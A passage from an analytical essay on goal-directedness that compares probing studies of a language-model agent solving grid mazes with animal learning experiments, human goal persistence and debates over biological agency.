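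A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it writes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) respond to doubts like those of Rajcic and Søgaard by combining tests of behaviour with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, a text grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time.

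As the number of obstacles increased, the proportion of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 100 per cent in grids without obstacles to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model could evidently apply its skill to new goal positions.

Arghal and colleagues used a locked door to test whether the model could use a means to a means. In some grids, the model had to fetch a key before it could pass the door, and it always succeeded. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. An agent that valued the key only for opening the door should have ignored it. Adams's heavily trained rats similarly kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted,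 though the model, unlike the rats, still had its goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association when it conflicts with its instructions. This is what messy goal-directedness would look like, but in a mild form, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of the grids without a door.

Just before the model began to reason in words, probes could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from its activity. The map showed approximately where the agent and the goal were but represented walls less well, which might explain why dense mazes were difficult. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from a bad map rather than a missing goal. The figure is hard to interpret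 without a comparison, because in open parts of a grid two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move could easily be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

The probes also recovered part of a plan. The best probe predicted the next move 66.5 per cent of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned, and 41.5 per cent of the time from activity recorded before. It predicted longer sequences better from the earlier activity, getting the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

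A plan that can be read from a model's activity isn't necessarily one that the model uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also makes this distinction for language models. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activity with activity from grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Editing a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect. They describe the causal link as an open challenge, so the evidence for separate representations is weaker here than in Sokoban.

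*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that most earlier research on planning in language models looked for signs of a goal, such as a word the model was going to write, and not for reasoning about the means of reaching it. For example, a model that has written only as far as "Texas" might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would be planning backward from "Austin" only if the representation also caused it to write the word "is" in between.

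An experiment on rhyming couplets meets this stricter standard. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that before a model wrote a line, it represented the rhyme that would end it. When they changed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it. The researchers had replaced the goal, and the model changed the means to suit it. Nothing blocked the old means, though, so the experiment is more like moving the reward than closing a route.

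The grids of Arghal and colleagues don't test a newly blocked route either, because every wall and door was visible from the start. They made everything visible partly because the language-model agents they observed, including some of the most advanced, did poorly when they could see only part of a grid, and often backtracked unnecessarily. An agent with a partial view finds out that a route is closed only when it gets there. It also has to remember where it has been and decide where to explore, so its poor performance doesn't show that it had lost its goal.

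## Is separate representation necessary, sufficient, or only a redescription?

The claim that separate representation explains how agents get past obstacles could fail in three ways. Agents might get past obstacles without it, or they might have it and still give up. "Representing goal and means separately" might also be only another way of saying that an agent finds other ways to its goal, in which case it would explain nothing.

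### Coping without separate representations

Separate representation is not necessary for every kind of obstacle. A tumbling bacterium gets out of small pockets, and a Bug robot gets out of large ones by following their walls. A bacterium can even switch to a second means when the first runs out. *E. coli* uses glucose before other sugars. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, two proteins that respond to the levels of these sugars switch on a group of genes called the lac operon, and the cell starts to digest lactose.

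*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) treats this as an example of multistability, in which a system can settle into any of several stable patterns depending on conditions. Liquid heated in a pan can also switch between patterns of flow, and nobody thinks the liquid represents a goal.

A defender of the claim can reply that such systems handle only a narrow range of obstacles. *E. coli* can change to lactose because it evolved a switch for doing so through natural selection, but it will starve in a solution of a sugar for which it has no enzymes. Okasha similarly points out that much of the behaviour of organisms is flexible only within narrow bounds, and that an ingenious experiment can make an apparently intelligent animal look rather dumb.

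Okasha takes from Barrett the idea that the spider *Portia* follows a rule of thumb, in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in its field of vision determines which way it moves at each moment. He concludes that the spider isn't planning. That is stronger than the evidence allows, since Cross and Jackson examined the same kind of behaviour and concluded that the spider does plan. The rule could be tested by making the only path to the prey a row of separate posts, each an easy jump from the last. A spider that depends on horizontal lines should fail, whereas one that represents where its jumps will take it might succeed.

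The reply about narrow range is testable only if researchers decide what counts as narrow before they see the results. Suppose a rat's cage has three side rooms, containing food, water and a nest. The rat can get into each room by climbing a rope, swimming along a channel, crawling through a tube or pulling a lever that opens a gate. When the experimenter disables one of these means, it stops working for all three rooms. There are 14 patterns of failure in which some means work and others don't, which gives 42 problems across the three goals.

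The experimenter trains the rat on 14 of these problems, so that it meets every goal and every kind of failure. In the other 28, the rat discovers what has failed while seeking one thing, and the experimenter then records its first choice when it wants another. A rat that finds the ropes gone while seeking food should not look for a rope when it becomes thirsty. If the rat represents its goals separately from what works, it should do about as well on the 28 new problems as on the familiar ones. If it instead stores a response to each problem, it should do well only on new problems that resemble old ones.

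With 10 goals and 20 kinds of means, there would be more than 10 million problems, far too many for any animal to practise. A table listing the right response to each would still pass the test, so separate representation isn't logically necessary. The claim is defensible only for agents with limited memory and experience. It would be false if such an agent solved the new problems and researchers found no internal states for goal and means that could change independently. The theorem about world models supports the weaker claim that an agent competent at enough long goals must encode what its actions do, whether or not it stores this separately from its goals.

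An animal could also fail the test and still have purposes. Okasha argues that Dickinson's requirements for goal-directed action are too strict, because they include the ability to learn that a reward now depends on a different action. He thinks an animal needs this ability for reasoning of the form "if I did this, I would get that", but not for acting from states like beliefs and desires. Scrub jays, for example, hide food where other birds can't see them. They might want to keep the food and represent where the other birds are without representing much about what each of their own actions brings about. If so, Dickinson's requirements are a poor test of whether jays have purposes, though they may still be a good guide to whether jays could find another way to keep their food when hiding it stopped working.

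### Why an agent with other options might give up

Representing a goal and its means separately is not sufficient for overcoming obstacles. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, use the example of someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner. Suppose this person, Ana, knows three shops that sell pasta sheets and how to get to each. The first has sold out, so she buys a takeaway and goes home. She represented her goal separately from several means of reaching it, but she gave up at the first failure.

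She may lack persistence. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions have inertia, so once an agent forms one, it stays in place unless something gives the agent reason to reconsider. In Holton and colleagues' summary of the philosophical account, reopening an intention takes more evidence than forming it did.

Reconsidering less often helps Ana keep to her plan. Suppose she would be happier with lasagne, but a passing temptation makes the takeaway look better one time in five. If she reconsiders ten times during the day and changes her mind whenever the takeaway looks better, her chance of making the lasagne is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If she reconsiders only twice, it is 64 per cent, even though she knows no more about the shops.

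Holton and colleagues give three reasons why people might hold on to goals. It saves them the effort of weighing every alternative again, protects their plans from short-lived temptations, and motivates them when the eventual benefit is distant or abstract. A footballer may join a game for the exercise and the company, but during the game she needs a more definite aim, and wanting to score gives her one.

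People can become attached to a goal before they invest anything in it. In one experiment the review describes, adults and children chose between two goals they would pursue later. Those who learned what the goals would require only after choosing tended to stick with their choice. They had not yet spent any time or effort on it, so the usual "sunk cost" explanation, that people are reluctant to waste past investment, can't account for this.

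People are often much more flexible about means than about goals. Someone who has decided on lasagne may drive across town for pasta sheets without considering another recipe. In a study of sequential decisions, people tended to choose a goal using cached values and then use model-based planning to reach it. These findings fit the first step of the claim about obstacles, that a goal can persist when a means fails, but they also show that something has to keep the goal in place. Representing the goal separately lets an agent hold on to it while changing the means. If Ana had a single state with the content "get pasta sheets from the first shop", making that state more persistent would only keep her trying at that shop after it had run out.

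### Knowing when to quit

Holton and colleagues discuss "Rubicon" models, in which an agent stops comparing goals once it has chosen one. This easily explains persistence but makes it hard to explain how anyone ever abandons a goal.

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that a persistent lack of progress makes people re-examine their strategy and their goal, and that they are much more likely to try another plan than to drop the goal. It points out that people feel disappointed when they give up a goal, not when they change plans. The paper's definition of a goal links a desired outcome to ways of tracking progress and to action plans. This is compatible with separate representation, which requires only that the plan can change while the outcome stays the same, as it can in the paper's account.

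Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare progress toward the current goal with a stored threshold, so they don't have to monitor every alternative. Similarly, a foraging animal leaves a patch when the patch yields less than the average for the area. In one experiment, participants worked toward a goal they had chosen while receiving news about its value and the value of the alternatives. As they progressed, they paid less attention to improvements in the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value.

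For Ana, a quitting rule can be simple. Let lasagne be worth 10 and the takeaway 8, and let a trip to another shop cost *c*. If the chance that the shop has pasta sheets is *p*, the trip is worth making when

2*p* > *c*

With a cost of 0.5, she should go if the chance is better than one in four. After one empty shelf, the chance is probably still well above that, so she gave up too soon. If the shopkeeper had told her about a national shortage, the chance might have dropped to one in ten, and she would have been right to stop after a single failure. O'Reilly and colleagues doubt that any balance between persevering and moving on is obviously best.

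Giving up early therefore does not always show that an agent lacks a second means, nor does persistence always show good control. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which more apathetic people persisted too long with a sequence of actions, apparently because they failed to disengage at the right moment.

### Dropping the old means and finding new ones

Ana might keep her goal and still drive back to the first shop out of habit. Suppose she scores each shop with a weighted average of its value in her plan and a cached value from past visits. The first shop has a plan value of 0, because it has sold out, and the second has 8. Their cached values are 10 and 2, because she usually goes to the first. If the plan value counts for 40 per cent of the score, the first shop scores 6 and the second 4.4, so she goes back to the first. If it counts for 60 per cent, the scores are 4 and 5.6, so she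 goes to the second, even though her knowledge is the same.

So an agent also needs to inhibit a failed response, or at least give it less weight for a while. The overtrained rats had a similar problem, because they kept their knowledge of the lever but that knowledge no longer controlled their pressing. The inhibition should probably be temporary, since the first shop will have pasta sheets again next week.

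None of this will help if all three shops have sold out. Ana then faces an unsolved obstacle and has to think of something else, such as making the sheets herself from flour and eggs. Her goal representation helps her judge an idea once she has it, because she can tell that thinly rolled dough would do and sliced bread would not. To come up with the idea, she also needs knowledge of the materials and skills she could combine, perhaps including how to use a rolling pin, which she learned while making pastry.

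Holton and colleagues suggest one way that people may build up such a stock. Children at play commit themselves to goals with no obvious use, such as stacking blocks to a certain height, and knock the tower down as soon as it is finished. Sticking to these goals may help them explore and practise new skills, which could give them more means of reaching useful goals later.

### More than one goal

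Getting past an obstacle to one of Ana's goals can defeat another. Suppose she wants to make lasagne and save money. She spends £10 on petrol to reach a distant shop that has pasta sheets, then refuses to pay £4 for the cheese. Each decision serves one of her goals, but she ends up with no lasagne and £10 less.

Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that agents need mechanisms to keep their goals from undermining each other. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends to think well of him. If he doesn't weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way, he will undo at one moment what he achieved at another. That makes it harder for him to achieve any goal, however well he calculates the best means at each moment.

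Shea compares two ways of describing artificial agents. Accounts of outcome-directedness are based only on whether a system's behaviour tends to produce certain outcomes. In accounts of goal-directedness, in his sense, real internal representations produce the behaviour. The behavioural accounts guarantee some coherence, because a system that keeps undoing its own work shows no stable pattern of pursuit. The representational accounts don't guarantee it, because a system could contain accurate representations of several goals and the means to each, and still act against itself.

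He adds that the danger grows as an agent's way of choosing actions becomes more complex. This seems especially true of an agent that can easily combine its knowledge with a new goal, since whichever goal is dominant can change how it uses everything it knows. The Bug robot can't have this problem because it stores only one target. Coherence therefore doesn't help explain how an agent gets round a single obstacle, but an agent with many goals needs it to benefit from getting round obstacles. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and accepts that people are normally rather incoherent.

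### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a well-known behavioural account. Taking what he called the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to do given its beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do that. A neighbour who knows that Ana wants lasagne and that she thinks the second shop has pasta sheets can predict where she will be in twenty minutes without any information about her brain.

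On Dennett's view, success of this kind justifies attributing a goal. Okasha reports that Dennett thought it a mistake to ask whether a behaviour really comes from states like beliefs and desires, and that he recommended the intentional stance to students of animal behaviour because it leads to testable hypotheses. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) see similar advantages in biological explanations that appeal to goals, which can be shorter and need less computation than a step-by-step account of the mechanism.

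Such an attribution becomes circular when it is used to explain the behaviour that justified it. If our only evidence that an animal represents its goal and its means separately is that it found another way, we can't use that representation to explain why it found another way. Tolman's definition of "expectation" had this fault. O'Reilly and colleagues recognise the same risk in their own field, where anything that drives behaviour can be called a "goal", and they rely on explicit computational models to avoid it.

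Dennett's neighbour can infer Ana's goal from what she does in the morning and use it to predict what she does in the afternoon. This isn't circular, because the prediction could be wrong. But he has only extended a pattern in her behaviour, without explaining what produces it. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict Ana. The claim that two kinds of internal state cause her flexibility around obstacles is stronger, because it is about what produces the behaviour.

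Collecting more examples of flexible behaviour may not settle what causes it. In Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action*, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer up Sarah, who likes them. Some philosophers say her liking lilies explains his action because he believes she likes them. Others say it explains his action because that type of action works when the recipient likes lilies. Butterfill shows that the two groups could agree on which facts explain every action and still disagree about why they explain it. He concludes that people sometimes act one way and sometimes the other, so neither account fits every action.

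### Change one state and predict the rest

A better way to avoid the circularity is to find evidence for the representations other than the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Suppose a hungry rat can get pellets by pressing a lever or pulling a chain, and knows where to find water. While everything is working normally, researchers identify one brain state that varies with how much the rat wants pellets and another that varies with what the lever delivers. Before changing each state, they write down what should happen as a result.

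| Change | If goal and means are separate | If each action has its own stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the state for wanting pellets | The rat presses and pulls less, but still drinks when thirsty | No single change reduces both pressing and pulling |
| Change the state for what the lever delivers, from pellets to water | The rat presses less when hungry and more when thirsty | No single change has both effects |
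| Change unrelated activity by the same amount | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

The explanation is no longer circular, because the researchers identified the two states before the rat met any obstacle. They could then disable the lever and predict that the rat will pull the chain, but only while its state for wanting pellets stays high. Outcome devaluation makes the first change in the table from outside the animal. Researchers made changes like the second from inside the Sokoban network when they edited its plans.

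Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains why such a test should look for effects on several behaviours. She asks when a state that directs what a system does counts as a representation and when it is only a trigger. Ward calls a motor neuron in the spinal cord a trigger because its one job is to make a muscle more likely to contract. She counts a directive state as a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome without depending on any particular behaviour. The rat's state for wanting pellets would meet this condition if it could lead to pressing, pulling or a new action, whichever worked.

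Ward's definition includes flexibility, so calling the state a representation may partly just redescribe that flexibility. But her definition also says that one state contributes to all the different behaviours, which could be false. A rat might have separate triggers for pressing and pulling, with nothing in common, and its behaviour might look equally flexible until researchers changed one of the triggers.

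The test has limits. A drug that reduces the rat's wish for pellets may also make it drowsy, so it matters that the rat still drinks. If an edit has no effect, the researchers may have changed the wrong state or changed it too little. Okasha points to a deeper limit. If an animal's behaviour looks intentional in every respect, no experiment on that behaviour can show whether it really is. But the claim about obstacles requires only two states that can vary independently and that together control what the animal does, and a sceptic about animal minds could accept the evidence for those.

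### Goals in biology

Biologists attribute goals much more widely than psychologists do, including to the growth of embryos, the repair of wounds, the migration of birds and the writing of articles. Okasha questions whether these attributions describe anything objective. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream. People also tend, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none, so these processes may have nothing in common except that they seem purposeful to us.

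Okasha argues that behaviour alone can't remove the doubt, because it usually fits many different goals. One of his examples shows that an experiment can narrow them down. Some plankton change their depth during the day. By shining artificial lights on them, experimenters can show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant. The benefit of moving is probably something else associated with the light, such as avoiding predators. The experiment distinguishes what the movement aims at from what it is good for, but it doesn't show that the plankton represent either.

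Okasha concludes that goal-directedness is an objective feature of living things only if goal-directed processes share an internal feature, such as a representation of the goal. This account is plausible for some animal behaviour. Applying it to a tadpole's development would presumably require the genome to represent the adult frog, which is far more controversial. If the processes have no such feature in common, he thinks we should stop treating them as one natural kind. McFarland goes further and holds that even human goal-directedness is a delusion, apparently because he doesn't believe in mental representations.

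The dispute has sharpened since some biologists began to describe every organism as an agent. Sultan and colleagues (2021) proposed a "biological agency perspective" to fill gaps in evolutionary theory, including how complex new traits such as the insect wing originate. Replying to this movement in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne call biological agency an empty concept.

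Their main argument, the circularity objection, is that a goal can't explain anything unless researchers can link it to some detectable feature of the organism other than the results of its behaviour. They give the example of a healing wound, where researchers can remove a signalling molecule and see what happens, but can't remove the wound's "agency" to see whether it still heals. The supposed goal of healing also doesn't help researchers predict when healing will go wrong, as when a tumour forms.

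DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. The first is adaptation, which all organisms have and natural selection explains. The second depends on mental representations of goals and occurs only in some animals with complex nervous systems. They think this leaves nothing for a general notion of agency to explain. Their distinction is close to the one between goal-oriented and goal-directed behaviour, so their criticism has little effect on the claim about obstacles, which concerns only agents that represent their goals.

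Experimenters can identify an animal's goal by altering the outcome and the means separately and observing how its behaviour changes. The claim that researchers can establish a goal unrelated to fitness only by asking a human being about it is therefore too strong.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball defends the idea of agency and accuses its critics of a category error. He regards agency as a phenomenon that needs explaining, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, rather than a rival to explanations by mechanism or natural selection. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not when a particular fox will turn or why it will sometimes decide that the chase isn't worth the effort. Ball grants that the circularity objection is "a good point", but answers that researchers can detect the decision-making circuits in the fox's brain, and that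 the processes governing a virus's path toward a bacterium are also detectable in principle.

The first half of this answer is sound, since researchers could identify and alter the fox's circuits. The second half is much weaker. Viruses that infect bacteria can't propel themselves, so they reach their hosts largely by drifting. Even if a virus did follow a bacterium, it could do so through a detectable mechanism that contains no goal.

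Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, offer a more practical defence. They adopt James's idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and they say that a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps scientists predict and control it well. This resembles Dennett's view but adds control. They cite an experiment in which a stimulus during the first 24 hours led an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. Because the researchers didn't have to direct each cell, Levin and Resnik infer that the stimulus prompted the tissue to solve the problem itself.

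Control of this kind is strong evidence that the tissue can do a great deal on its own. It does not show that the tissue holds a goal apart from the means, because a small push can also set off a long line of dominoes, each of which has only one thing to do. Quanta Magazine's *Is life just different* (2026) reports that DiFrisco still regards agency as a psychological concept that biologists should not extend to all life. An experiment could help test whether the tissue holds a separate goal. Researchers would alter whatever stores the shape the tissue is building, leave its methods of growth and repair unchanged, and then obstruct the usual course of growth. If the cells reached the new shape by another course, that would be a reason to say that the tissue does hold such a goal. If they only carried on with the next step of the old sequence, their growth would be more like the falling dominoes.
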